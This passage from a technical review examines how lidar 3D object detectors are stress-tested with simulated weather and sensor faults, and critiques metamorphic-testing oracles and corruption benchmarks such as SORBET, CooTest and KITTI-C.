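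Choosing the deleted points at random is a poor guess. Under LISA's detection rule with a maximum range of 120 metres, a panel that reflects 50% of the light disappears beyond 89 metres and one that reflects 5% disappears beyond 28 metres. Repainting the car from 50% to 5% reflectivity should therefore remove no points at 20 metres and nearly all of them at 40 metres, leaving those on its licence plate and lights. A random 60% loss matches neither case. Real cars have curved panels and many angles, so partial losses do occur, but they should affect whole patches of the surface. Deleting the points with the weakest recorded echoes first would be more realistic, if the sensor's intensity scale is known.

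Crosstalk happens when a pulse from another vehicle's lidar reaches the receiver. Kong and colleagues simulate it by choosing a random percentage of the points in the scan and adding a large Gaussian offset to each coordinate. This moves points to places where the sensor could not have recorded them. A stray pulse's false arrival time produces a false range, but the sensor still places the point in the direction its own laser was pointing. At a distance of 20 metres, a sideways offset of 3 metres moves a point by 8.5°, or about 21 beam gaps.

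A more realistic version would keep each point's direction and replace its range. The new range would still be a guess, because it depends on when the two sensors fire. Kong and colleagues describe the false points as lying between the vehicles, but their Gaussian offsets place them around solid surfaces. Their printed formula also adds an offset from the same distribution to the intensity. KITTI's intensities run from 0 to 1, so an offset sized for distances in metres would produce impossible values.

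### Ranging errors of a few centimetres

A lidar that mistimes an echo by 0.13 nanoseconds gets the range wrong by 2 centimetres. The error moves the point along its beam:

p′ = p · (1 + e/R)

Here p is the point's position relative to the sensor, R is its range and e is the range error. Drawing a new e for every point simulates random noise, and using one e for a whole ring simulates a badly calibrated laser. The geometry is exact, but the distribution of e is a guess unless the tester has measured it. The recorded scan already contains the sensor's own error, so adding independent noise with the same standard deviation makes the standard deviation of the total error 41% larger than the real sensor's.

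Many tests instead shift x, y and z separately, which also moves points sideways. Kong and colleagues do this to simulate motion blur on bumpy roads. Real motion would displace neighbouring points together, so shifting each point independently resembles sensor noise more than motion.

### SORBET: errors from the data sheet

In *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2025) object that many corruption tests use errors far larger than a working sensor would make. Their framework, SORBET, takes its values from manufacturers' data sheets and from earlier measurements of how a car's colour affects the number of lidar points it returns. The listed ranging error is 2 centimetres for the Velodyne HDL-32E, 5 for the HDL-64E and up to 10 for the Ouster OS2. Pham and colleagues chose the smallest of these, reasoning that larger errors would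 only do more damage.

SORBET has four kinds of perturbation:

- **Range error.** Points move by at most 2 centimetres in three dimensions combined. The program shifts the whole scan, only the points on labelled obstacles, or all the points on an obstacle in the same direction. It draws the shifts from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distribution.
- **Missing points.** The program deletes one point in 10,000, either from the whole scan or from the obstacles. A single obstacle loses at most one point.
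- **Reflectivity.** To turn a white car black, the program deletes 60% of the points on each obstacle. To turn a blue car white, it copies 67% of them and shifts the copies by up to 2 centimetres.
- **Error that grows with distance.** Points on obstacles move by up to 2.5 centimetres within 30 metres of the sensor, 4 centimetres between 30 and 60 metres, and 8 centimetres beyond.

Pham and colleagues made 15 altered copies of each of 3,769 KITTI scans, applying one perturbation to each copy. They tested PointPillars, PointRCNN, the voxel detectors Voxel R-CNN and TED, and the detector in Apollo 5.5, Baidu's self-driving software. The next table shows the change in the number of detected obstacles as a percentage of the number detected in the original scans. Where they tried three distributions, it gives the largest change.

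| Detector | Obstacles found originally | 2 cm, whole scan | 2 cm, obstacles only | 2 cm, same direction | 2.5–8 cm, by distance | 60% of points deleted | 67% of points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 13,296 | 9.6% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 6.3% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 17.5% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 13.2% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11,908 | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 5.2% |
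| TED | 13,064 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| Apollo | 9,777 | 6.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The paper's headline figure, 23.5% fewer obstacles detected, is for PointRCNN in a test that removed 60% of the points on every obstacle. Centimetre errors changed the number of obstacles detected by at most 17.5%, which is still a lot for a shift no larger than the sensor's stated accuracy.

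Some of these changes are small. SORBET requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so a car whose IoU falls from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as lost. Pham and colleagues therefore also counted the boxes that moved by more than 10 centimetres along any axis. Gaussian shifts of the whole scan moved 19.1% of PointRCNN's boxes by that much, compared with 4.5% for PointPillars and 1.6% for TED. The largest deviation they report for PointPillars is 2.3 metres.

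PointRCNN was far more sensitive than PointPillars, although it has no grid. A grid might be expected to make a detector more fragile, since in PointPillars a shift of 2 centimetres along one axis moves about one point in eight into the next 16-centimetre square. TED was the most robust, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its use of extra depth information. The first version of their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024), adds that TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and easier to find with disturbed points. Comparing these two with the other three detectors is therefore not quite fair.

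The paper states that detectors typically amplify a 2-centimetre shift five to eight times. According to the paper's first version, the medians behind that range cover only deviations above 10 centimetres, so the factor could not have been lower than five.

Uniform noise also gave strange results. When the program shifted only the points on obstacles, uniform noise changed no detections in PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN or TED, while Gaussian noise within the same limit changed 391, 533 and 255 respectively. Pham and colleagues suggest that the detectors' boxes were already offset from the labels and that background points matter too, but both explanations apply equally to Gaussian noise. The uniform noise may not have been added to the scans at all, which would be worth checking.

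Apollo's results are open to a similar doubt. Deleting at most one point per obstacle moved 12.5% of its boxes by more than 10 centimetres, almost as many as the 13.2% for Gaussian shifts of every point on the obstacles. Pham and colleagues attribute this to Apollo adding up confidence over all the points in a region, so that one missing point can push an obstacle below the cut-off. That could explain lost obstacles, but the same pattern could appear if Apollo's output varied between runs on identical scans. The first version reports that PointRCNN's total differed by four to seven obstacles when it processed identical scans repeatedly, while PointPillars gave the same result every time, but it gives no such figure for Apollo. Running Apollo twice on unchanged scans would show how much its output varies. Until then, the claim that removing one or two points degrades detection rests mainly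 on Apollo, because the same deletion changed only 0.1% of PointRCNN's detections and none in the other three detectors.

The reflectivity perturbations are the least certain part of the design. In the first version, Pham and colleagues say they couldn't find point counts for each colour and material, so they assumed one set of colour measurements would apply to all obstacles. Adding 67% more points is especially doubtful. White paint can add points only from beams that already hit the car without producing one, because it doesn't make the sensor fire more beams.

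Pham and colleagues also retrained the three detectors other than TED and Apollo on a mix of one-third original and two-thirds altered scans. After training with 60% of the points deleted, the detectors found 6.5–10.8% more obstacles in scans with that fault, but 4.4–5.1% fewer in the original scans. Training with 2-centimetre shifts improved detection less, but caused almost no loss on the original scans.

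Finally, they fed the box errors into two programs that predict where other road users will go. The predicted paths usually moved by less than 30 centimetres. The largest error, 9.77 metres, occurred when they replaced an obstacle's position in one frame with its position from the previous frame, as might happen after a missed detection. In a simulator, Apollo sometimes made brief, unnecessary stops, but it kept to its planned path.

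## Deciding when a changed detection counts as a failure

After running a detector on a source scan and its follow-up, a tester has two lists of boxes and needs a rule for comparing them. The choice of rule can greatly affect how many tests fail. In one study of half a million tests, about 48,000 failed under one rule and 342 under another.

### Why the two lists are never equal

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), which deals with camera images, writes a detector's output as a set of triples. In similar notation, a lidar detector D turns a scan x into

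D(x) = {(b₁, l₁, c₁), …, (b_N, l_N, c_N)}

where b is a box, l its class and c its confidence score. If T_s is a transformation of severity s, the basic metamorphic relation is

D(T_s(x)) = D(x), for every source scan x and every s up to s_max

The tester chooses s_max as the highest severity at which the answer should stay the same.

If the relation requires detections to stay exactly the same, almost every test will violate it. A box consists of seven numbers, and dimming a few points can change all of them by a millimetre or so. PointRCNN, whose output varies between runs, would sometimes fail even with no transformation. Dense fog can also erase a car from the detector's input, but the relation would still require the detector to report it.

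*DeepTest* (2017), which tested networks that steer a car from camera images, describes the trade-off. A tight relation produces many false alarms, and a loose one misses real errors. Its solution was to accept a steering angle on an altered image if

(error on the altered image)² ≤ λ · (mean squared error on the original images)

with λ as an adjustable tolerance. A lidar tester could do something similar by measuring how far a detector's boxes usually are from the labels in a small clear-weather dataset, then ignoring changes of about that size. The drawback is that a less accurate detector gets a more lenient test.

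### Matching boxes by their overlap

Most testers start by pairing the boxes. A source box has a match if the follow-up output contains a box of the same class that overlaps it with an IoU of at least τ, often 0.5 or 0.7. A source box without a match is a lost object, and a follow-up box without one is a new object. The pairing is rarely ambiguous, because two boxes with an IoU above 0.5 share more than half of each box's volume, so one box can't match two boxes that don't overlap each other.

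A tester who uses a single IoU threshold can't distinguish a detection that has vanished from one that has moved. If a box 3.9 metres long moves forward by 1.5 metres, the IoU is 0.44, so with a threshold of 0.5 the tester records one lost object and one new one. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*. They call an object missing if no detection touches its labelled box, and count a localisation failure if the IoU is above 0 but no higher than 0.5. Their definitions use labels, but a tester can use source detections instead.

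The same threshold is also much stricter for small objects. A shift of 20 centimetres reduces the IoU to 0.90 for a car of that length, but to 0.50 for a pedestrian 60 centimetres deep. Testers can lower the threshold for pedestrians, as Pham and colleagues did in SORBET, or limit the shift in centimetres instead.

Confidence cut-offs can also cause false alarms. Suppose the detector reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. A car that drops from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears from the output, although its score has hardly changed. One remedy is to use two cut-offs, for example by including only source boxes that score above 0.6 and accepting follow-up matches that score as low as 0.3. Small drops in confidence then don't count as failures, but the test also excludes every object that scored 0.6 or lower in clear weather, and those may be the first to disappear in fog.

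### A limit on the fall in AP

A tester can set a limit on how far average precision (AP) may fall over the whole test set, instead of judging individual boxes. This tolerates small box shifts and takes every confidence cut-off into account. But calculating AP requires labels, and metamorphic testing is meant to avoid the need for them.

A tester can avoid this by treating the source detections as labels. An unchanged output then scores 100, and the score measures agreement with the source detections rather than accuracy. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) define relations of this form for their tool V2XGen in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*. When V2XGen inserts a car into a scan, the expected output is the set of source detections plus the new car's box, whose position is already known. The paper uses a criterion derived from AP instead of strict equality, because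 strict equality would produce many false alarms when the boxes drift even slightly.

AP can hide a serious failure in an average, and the way it is calculated can also exaggerate a small one. V2XGen's evaluation averages precision over 11 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Suppose a detector's highest recall falls from 0.71 to 0.69, and its precision at that end of the curve is 50%. The detector no longer reaches the 0.7 level, so AP drops by 4.5 points. With 40 levels, the same change lowers AP by only 1.25 points. If a test allows AP to drop by at most three points, the same detections would therefore fail with 11 levels and pass with 40.

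### Excusing objects with too few points

A more direct way to deal with erased cars is to count how many of each object's points survive the transformation. If fewer than n remain inside the source box, the tester doesn't count losing the object as a failure. This needs no labels, but the program has to track individual points, or it might count a point from a snowflake inside the box as part of the car.

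The difficulty is choosing n. It could be 40, Cui and colleagues' figure for annotators, or 62, the number of points Richter and colleagues' 64-beam detector needed for a 50% chance of finding an object. Neither number is much of a guide for a particular car, because 20 points spread over the car's back and side may show its shape better than 60 on its bumper.

A fixed minimum number of points also excuses too many missed detections. Many distant cars have fewer than 40 points even in clear weather. If the detector finds such a car with 20 points but misses it after one is removed, the low point count is not a good reason to excuse the miss. It makes more sense to excuse a miss only if the object has few points left and has lost a large share of its original points.

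The excused cases are still unsafe, even with a sensible minimum. A car that fog has removed from the scan is still on the road. The detector isn't at fault, but a vehicle that relies on this sensor has to slow down or use other sensors. If a report leaves out these objects, readers can't tell how often that happens.

### Rules that work in one direction

Some transformations justify only half of the basic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes a pattern for such cases, in which the follow-up output should be a subset of the source output:

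D(T_s(x)) ⊆ D(x)

One criterion in lidar testing is that the detector should report no new objects in the transformed scan. This suits transformations that only remove points, such as deleting beams, because a scan with less information should not reveal an additional car. The test still has to match boxes between the two scans, since no box from the transformed scan will be exactly equal to one from the original.

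The opposite rule, D(x) ⊆ D(T_s(x)), requires that no detected object disappear. It suits tests that add stray points, such as the one by Zhou and Sun in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*. The detector might report the extra points as a new object, but they should not make it miss a nearby obstacle.

Each rule misses the failures that the other one finds. A detector that reports nothing in fog passes the "no new objects" test, and one that fills the road with imaginary cars can pass the "no lost objects" test. These are extreme cases, but *MarMot* (2023), a paper on monitoring self-driving systems, warns more generally that satisfying a metamorphic relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

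A new object isn't always an error, either, because removing points may delete clutter that had kept the detector from finding a real car. *META²V2V*, a method for testing vehicles that exchange data, has one relation that requires a system to do better with perfect information than with disturbed information, and another that requires that the disturbance not make it much worse. A detector that finds more real cars in fog than in clear air violates the first relation but not the second. That may be worth investigating, but it is a different problem from losing cars.

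### One scan under eight rules

Suppose a detector finds ten cars in a clear scan, all of them real, and a tester applies LISA's fog with a visibility of 300 metres. In the follow-up, the detector finds seven cars and nothing new. Six of the seven boxes have hardly moved, and the seventh has an IoU of 0.65 with its source box. The other three cars are missing:

- A car at 80 metres had 15 points and has 1 left.
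- A car at 70 metres had 20 points and has 3 left.
- A white car at 40 metres had 64 points and has 60 left.

These numbers are plausible for LISA's detection rule with a maximum range of 120 metres. At 70 and 80 metres, the rule deletes everything except retroreflectors such as licence plates. At 40 metres, it keeps every surface that reflects more than about 22% of the light.

| Rule | What the tester records | Verdict |
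|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | All ten source boxes changed or missing | Fail |
| Matching at IoU 0.7 | 4 lost, 1 new | Fail |
| Matching at IoU 0.5 | 3 lost | Fail |
| AP may fall by 5 points, this scan only | AP falls from 100 to 70 | Fail |
| AP may fall by 5 points, over 100 scans | AP falls from 100 to 97.5 | Pass |
| IoU 0.5, at least 10 points left | 1 lost | Fail |
| IoU 0.5, at least 62 points left | None lost | Pass |
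| No new objects, IoU 0.5 | None new | Pass |

The AP values assume an IoU threshold of 0.5, 40 recall levels, ten cars in every scan and no change in the other 99 scans. With 11 recall levels, AP over the 100 scans would fall to 90.9 instead of 97.5, and the detector would fail.

The test fails under five of the eight rules, but only the rule with a minimum of 10 points singles out the white car, the only loss that clearly needs an explanation. A tester who records only "pass" or "fail" can't see this difference. Saving the lost objects, their distances and the number of points before and after the transformation is more useful, because the tester can then apply another rule later without rerunning the detector.

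If the minimum is raised from 10 to 62 points, missing the white car no longer counts as a failure either, even though the car kept 94% of its points. But the car started with only 64 points, which may have been close to the limit of what this detector can find. A tiny change of any kind might have made the detector miss it, so this one violation is weak evidence that the detector has a problem with fog.

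### Random draws and seeds

Deciding whether a changed detection counts as a failure requires repeating the test, because the simulated weather is partly random. LISA's fog adds random range noise to every surviving point, so each run produces a slightly different scan. Rain and snow vary more, because a drop or flake may hide a point in one run but not in the next. The follow-up scan therefore depends on the source scan, the severity and a set of random numbers.

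A program generates the simulation's random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same noise, raindrops and snowflakes. If the tester saves the seed with each violation, an engineer can reproduce the exact scan. Using the same seeds for every detector also makes comparisons fairer, because every detector faces the same simulated conditions. Some detectors use random numbers of their own, and the tester has to keep those seeds constant too.

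One seed still gives only one example of the weather. Suppose the tester repeats the fog with 20 seeds and the detector loses the white car in 3 of them. The estimated chance of losing it is 15%, with a standard error of

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. The tester should also run the 20 seeds with the fog density set to zero, which leaves LISA's noise and its fixed detection limit in place. If the detector loses the car in 2 or 3 of those runs as well, the fog is probably not the cause.

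Repeating a test with different random seeds can also inflate the number of failures. If a detector has a 5% chance of losing a car in each run, the chance that it loses the car at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester who counts a scan as failed after a single violation can produce more failures by adding runs. Reporting the share of runs that failed avoids this. Twenty runs on one scan also provide less information than runs on 20 different scans, because the runs on one scan all show the same cars in the same places.

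Fixed seeds are good for finding the cause of a failure and for checking a repair. But if developers use the same seeds for months, they may end up with a detector that copes with those particular simulated raindrops and not with rain in general, so a final assessment needs new seeds.

### LiRTest and CooTest

An Guo, Yang Feng and Zhenyu Chen introduced LiRTest in 2022 as a metamorphic testing tool for the lidar detectors of a single vehicle. V2XGen's AP-based criterion comes from LiRTest, whose operators include moving, rotating and scaling objects in a scan. V2XGen changes objects by deleting them and rendering new ones with a simulated lidar, so that the points fit the new position. Its developers compared it with a baseline that combined LiRTest's three operators with simpler methods for inserting and deleting objects. They measured realism with the Fréchet range distance, which compares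 a neural network's responses to real and synthetic scans and is lower when the synthetic scans are more realistic. Averaged over five repetitions, V2XGen's distance was 5.2% lower than the baseline's after one change to a scene and 12.5% lower after three. This suggests that small flaws in the operators add up, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to LiRTest's operators.

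*CooTest* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to cooperative perception, in which several vehicles share lidar data to find objects that one vehicle can't detect alone. Three of its seven operators use LISA to simulate rain, snow and fog. The other four simulate communication delays, errors in the vehicles' relative positions and two kinds of data loss. For each scene, the program draws a random severity, with rain between 0.1 and 10 mm/h, snow between 0.1 and 2.4 mm/h and visibility in fog between 200 and 1,000 metres. All vehicles in a scene get the same weather settings.

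The tests covered six cooperative systems on V2V4Real, a dataset of real drives. On average, AP fell by 20.6% in rain, 21.7% in snow and 22.3% in fog. The two kinds of data loss lowered AP by 16% and 20.3%, delays by 8.3% and position errors by 1.8%. Across all seven operators, the system that merges finished detections from each vehicle lost the least, with AP falling from 55.1 to 48.7. F-Cooper, which merges intermediate features from the vehicles' neural networks, lost the most, with AP falling from 60.7 to 45.4.

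Guo and colleagues treat these drops as evidence that CooTest finds defects, but they set no minimum size for a drop. They also calculate AP from all the dataset's labels, including those for cars that have no points left after the simulated weather is applied. Averaged over the six systems, AP fell by about 13% for cars within 30 metres and about 31% for cars beyond 50 metres. Some of the extra loss at long range may be due to cars with no points left.

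The similar results for rain, snow and fog are also suspicious, as are the matching rain and snow scores in Kilic and colleagues' own tests. Rain of 5 mm/h leaves about 91% of the echo from a surface 50 metres away, while fog with a visibility of 600 metres leaves 61%. Both settings are near the middle of CooTest's ranges, yet rain and fog reduced AP by almost the same amount. LISA's detection limit could again be the reason. Running CooTest at zero severity would show how much of the 20% is due to weather.

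CooTest's other criterion, the misleading cooperation error, handles missing points much better. This error occurs when a vehicle detects a labelled object from its own scan but loses it after adding data from other vehicles. The vehicle's own scan had enough points to find the object, so a lack of points can't explain the loss. A similar check could work for ordinary lidar detectors. If one detector loses a car in simulated fog and another still finds it in the same foggy scan, the remaining points were evidently sufficient. The check would need no annotation if it used detections from the original scan instead of labels, although it could miss a weakness that both detectors share.

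CooTest can also choose which scenes to keep without using labels. For each box that the vehicle detects alone, it calculates the share of the box's volume that the cooperative boxes cover and multiplies this by the box's confidence. It adds up the results, divides by the number of boxes in each of the two outputs, and keeps the scenes with the lowest scores. When Guo and colleagues kept 10% of the scenes this way, the selection contained 1,202 misleading cooperation errors for the system that merges finished detections, compared with 454 in a random selection of the same size.

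Dividing by the number of cooperative boxes lowers the score when cooperation finds additional cars, which is its purpose. If the cooperative system finds all ten cars that the vehicle found alone, plus ten more, its score is half as high as if it had found only the original ten, and the program treats the scene as more suspicious. The program may also favour scenes with many false boxes, which lower AP without adding to the count of misleading cooperation errors. That would fit the results for one system, V2VNet, whose AP was 15.9 in the selected scenes and 53.1 in random ones, even though the selection contained only a third more of these errors.

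### From 48,000 failures to 342

Selecting scenes reduces the number of tests a person has to inspect. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the failures after running the tests. They derived seven transformations from interviews with industry experts about defects, so that a safety engineer can trace each test to a known problem. They then ran half a million tests on five lidar detection systems and two datasets.

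Under criteria based on IoU, about 48,000 tests failed, or nearly one in ten. Speth and colleagues then used rules based on the test vehicle's expected lane. One of these rules counts a failure only if an object's box shifts out of that lane between the source and follow-up outputs, and it left 342 failures. At ten minutes each, one person could inspect those in 57 hours, while inspecting 48,000 would take 8,000 hours, or about four working years.

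The lane rule matters for safety because if a detector wrongly places the car directly ahead in the next lane, the vehicle may treat its own lane as free and drive into the car. Speth and colleagues also have rules for the opposite error, in which a box shifts into the vehicle's lane and might cause unnecessary braking. Many IoU failures are harmless by comparison. A box 1.8 metres wide falls below an IoU of 0.7 after moving sideways by 32 centimetres, but the centre of a car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would have to move 1.75 metres to cross the line. Pham and colleagues found that disturbed boxes usually changed predicted paths by less than 30 centimetres, which also suggests that most small shifts matter little.

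But the rule misses errors along the road. If a detector places the car ahead 10 metres too far away on a straight road, the box is still in the lane and the test passes. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers that distance in 0.7 seconds. Such an error could be more dangerous than many sideways shifts, and an IoU test would have caught it. Limiting how far the near end of a box may move away from the vehicle would catch these errors without bringing back all the harmless failures.

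A lane-based rule also leaves out people and vehicles about to enter the lane. A cyclist at a junction, a pedestrian at the kerb and an oncoming car during a left turn are all outside the lane when the vehicle most needs to detect them. On a bend, the result depends on how well the program predicts the lane. A car that disappears has no new position, so the tester has to specify whether it counts as "shifted out".

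Other safety measures would select different failures. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022) evaluated detectors on two datasets with a measure designed for safety and identified many unsafe situations that the standard mAP score does not single out. This is a good reason to look beyond IoU and AP, but a single lane rule may also miss important failures.

The small number of remaining failures also limits what a tester can conclude from them. Five detectors, two datasets and seven transformations give 70 combinations. If Speth and colleagues ran them all, each combination had about five lane failures on average, too few to say confidently that one detector handles a particular defect better than another. The 48,000 IoU failures are better suited to such comparisons, even if most are harmless.

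A tester can check whether the filter hides dangerous failures by inspecting a random sample of the failures it removed. If a person inspects 300 of the roughly 47,700 discarded failures and finds none that are dangerous, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be 477 dangerous failures, more than the total number of failures the filter kept. Sampling more heavily from groups such as lost pedestrians and cars whose boxes moved farther away would make better use of the same hours. The lane rule is safest when testers use it to choose which failures to inspect first and keep the rest for sampling.

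## Corruption benchmarks and the detectors that lost most

A corruption benchmark measures the fall in AP over a whole labelled dataset, so it avoids the problem of judging individual boxes. In every KITTI test of rain, snow or fog described below that included both detectors, PointPillars lost a larger share of its accuracy than PV-RCNN, and the same happened in real fog. The size of the loss is much less consistent than this ranking. On KITTI, a large part of the loss in simulated rain seems to come from how the dataset stores intensities.

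### Two datasets called KITTI-C

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 corruptions for lidar and cameras, each with five severities, and applies them to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Its count of 24 models includes PointPillars three times, once for each dataset, and only eight of the designs use lidar alone. On KITTI, 19 of the corruptions affect lidar. Four simulate weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), six simulate sensor faults, and the other nine alter the points on objects, for example by stretching or shearing a car.

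Robo3D, the benchmark by Kong and colleagues, tests seven detectors on KITTI under eight corruptions, each at three severities. The corruptions include fog, snow and wet roads, but not rain.

In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested eight detectors, not including PointPillars, on KITTI alone, with 25 corruptions at five severities. They simulated rain and snow with LISA and fog with Hahner and colleagues' simulator.

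The first two benchmarks each include an altered version of KITTI named "KITTI-C". Both versions start from the same 3,769 validation scans but change them differently, so a KITTI-C score means little without its creators' names. Even the fog differs, although both groups used Hahner and colleagues' model. Dong and colleagues made the fog denser by raising α from 0.005 to 0.06. Kong and colleagues describe picking α at random from six values, one of which is zero, and raising the backscatter coefficient β from 0.008 to 0.05 and then 0.2. Kong and colleagues' severity levels therefore differ in clutter but not in visibility. Their β values are also far too high. At α = 0.06, a medium that scattered light equally in all directions would have a β of about 0.005, and Hahner and colleagues' rule gives 0.0009.

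Both groups also have a benchmark called nuScenes-C. In simulated snow, PointPillars kept more than 99% of its score on Dong and colleagues' version and 68% on Kong and colleagues'. The simulated snow itself must account for much of this difference. Dong and colleagues suggest that their detectors coped well because they had already trained on the rainy scenes in nuScenes, but Kong and colleagues' detectors also trained on nuScenes and lost about a third of their scores.

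These detectors all date from between 2018 and about 2022, so their scores don't show how a current detector would perform in fog. Chandorkar and colleagues' 2026 attacks on newer models don't show this either. The old scores are still useful for checking how much a ranking depends on the metric and whether the usual explanations for the ranking are correct.

### Four ways to rank the same detectors

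The simplest metric is the AP that a detector still reaches on the altered scans. An evaluator can also subtract this from the clean AP to get the points lost, or divide the points lost by the clean AP to get the share lost. Kong and colleagues use a fourth metric, the error relative to a baseline detector:

relative error = 100 × Σ (100 − AP) / Σ (100 − AP of the baseline)

The sums run over the three severities of one corruption, and the final score is the average over all eight corruptions. The baseline is CenterPoint, a detector that finds the centres of objects before estimating their boxes. In snow, PointPillars had an average AP of 35.77 and CenterPoint had 48.56. Subtracting each from 100 gives errors of 64.23 and 51.44, so the relative error of PointPillars was 100 × 64.23/51.44, or about 125.

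The next table shows all four metrics for their KITTI results. Part-A², a voxel detector, appears in two versions, one of which starts from preset boxes called anchors.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP on altered scans | Points lost | Share lost | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A², no anchors | 76.28 | 62.45 | 13.8 | 18.1% | 82.2 |
| Part-A², anchors | 73.98 | 59.68 | 14.3 | 19.3% | 88.6 |
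| PV-RCNN | 72.36 | 59.14 | 13.2 | 18.3% | 90.0 |
| PointRCNN | 70.26 | 58.64 | 11.6 | 16.5% | 91.9 |
| SECOND | 68.49 | 56.81 | 11.7 | 17.1% | 95.9 |
| CenterPoint | 68.70 | 54.78 | 13.9 | 20.3% | 100.0 |
| PointPillars | 66.70 | 49.98 | 16.7 | 25.1% | 110.7 |

PointPillars comes last on every metric, but which detector comes first depends on the metric. Part-A² without anchors has the highest score on altered scans and the lowest relative error, but it started from a higher score, and its score fell further than those of PointRCNN, SECOND or PV-RCNN.

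Relative error depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness, so a detector can score better than the baseline even when the corruption affects neither. On simulated wet roads, the mAP of Part-A² without anchors went from 76.28 to 76.29, and that of CenterPoint, the baseline, from 68.70 to 68.71. Part-A² still had a relative error of 76, against 100 for the baseline, because its clean mAP was higher.

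The choice of metric also explains why the other two benchmarks seem to disagree. Dong and colleagues looked at the AP that remained and concluded that robustness goes together with clean accuracy. Li and colleagues looked at the points lost and concluded that more accurate detectors tend to be less robust. Both patterns can exist in the same data. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the voxel detector BtcDet lost the most points, 12.2 on average, and CenterPoint the fewest, 10.1. But BtcDet started at 87.3 and CenterPoint at 82.1, so BtcDet was still three points ahead on the altered scans. An engineer choosing a detector would presumably prefer BtcDet, while someone studying what makes a detector fragile would be more interested in the points lost.

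Kong and colleagues and Li and colleagues both call their main metric mCE, for mean corruption error, but define it differently. Kong and colleagues measure error relative to CenterPoint, which therefore scores 100, while Li and colleagues measure the points of accuracy lost, which for CenterPoint is 10.09.

A single overall ranking is a poor guide to a detector's robustness, as PointRCNN's results show. It lost the smallest share of its score among the seven detectors in Robo3D, but the largest share, 14.1%, among the eight tested by Li and colleagues. Much of its advantage in Robo3D comes from one corruption, which simulates a sensor with fewer beams and fewer points per beam. Without it, SECOND would be slightly ahead.

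Of the six lidar detectors that Dong and colleagues tested on KITTI-C, 3DSSD, a point-based detector built for speed, lost the most. Its AP fell from 80.03 to 60.55, a loss of 24.3%. SECOND lost the least, at 13.7%, followed by PV-RCNN and Part-A². PointRCNN was fourth, with a loss of 15.9%, and PointPillars lost 16.5%. The PointRCNN figure is calculated from its fall in AP from 80.57 to an average of 67.74. Dong and colleagues report a loss of 13.61%, which would make PointRCNN the most robust of the six.

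### Averages that mix weather with bent cars

A benchmark's overall average also depends on which corruptions its designers included. On Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, shearing the points on each object cut PV-RCNN's AP from 84.39 to 47.72, a larger drop than simulated rain, snow or fog caused. Shear changes the shape of a car in ways that no weather or sensor fault would. In tests by Li and colleagues, shear lowered scores by an average of 39.7 points and another shape distortion lowered them by 34.9, compared with 26.5 for rain and 1.9 for fog. The weather results are therefore a better guide than the overall average to how detectors handle bad weather.

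Some other large losses reflect the test more than the detector. The most damaging corruption in Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C was an error in motion compensation, the correction for the vehicle's own movement. It reduced CenterPoint's mAP from 59.28 to 11.02. Even at its lowest level, 0.02, the noise in the rotation matrix typically moves a point 40 metres away by about 80 centimetres. Narrowing the lidar's field of view in the same benchmark reduced CenterPoint's mAP to 20.84. The evaluation still includes labels outside the remaining view, so no lidar-only detector could have avoided most of that loss.

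Li and colleagues also counted different types of error. They call a detection "missed" if its box touches no labelled object, so the count covers false alarms and excludes cars that the detector failed to report. The share of these false alarms fell from 46.0% to 38.5% in rain, but recall, which does count lost cars, dropped by 24.9 points in rain and 36.2 in snow. The proportion of boxes that touched a car but fit it poorly rose from 9.8% to 17.4% in rain, so the detectors lost some cars and placed their boxes badly on others.

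### Three detectors in LISA's weather

Kilic and colleagues trained three detectors on ordinary KITTI scans and tested them in LISA's simulated rain, snow and fog. The detectors were PointPillars, PV-RCNN and deformable PV-RCNN, which shifts its keypoints to fit objects better. The scores are 3D AP for cars at the moderate difficulty level.

| Detector | Clear | Rain | Snow | Moderate fog | Strong fog |
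|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 74.83 | 29.23 | 30.27 | 28.71 | 23.23 |
| PV-RCNN | 79.40 | 56.31 | 56.32 | 42.96 | 31.17 |
| Deformable PV-RCNN | 82.99 | 41.79 | 55.50 | 43.55 | 35.48 |

In rain, PointPillars lost 45.6 points, almost twice as many as PV-RCNN. The difference nearly disappeared in strong fog, where all three detectors lost between 47 and 52 points. The detector's design probably matters less when fog has removed most of the lidar returns from a car.

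Deformable PV-RCNN's result is harder to explain. It did about as well as PV-RCNN in snow and fog but was 14.5 points worse in rain. LISA simulates rain and snow with the same algorithm, so it's not obvious why the new keypoints would work so much worse in rain. The rain rates and drops are random, and the paper reports one score per condition, so it would be worth repeating the test with new random numbers before looking for a cause in the architecture.

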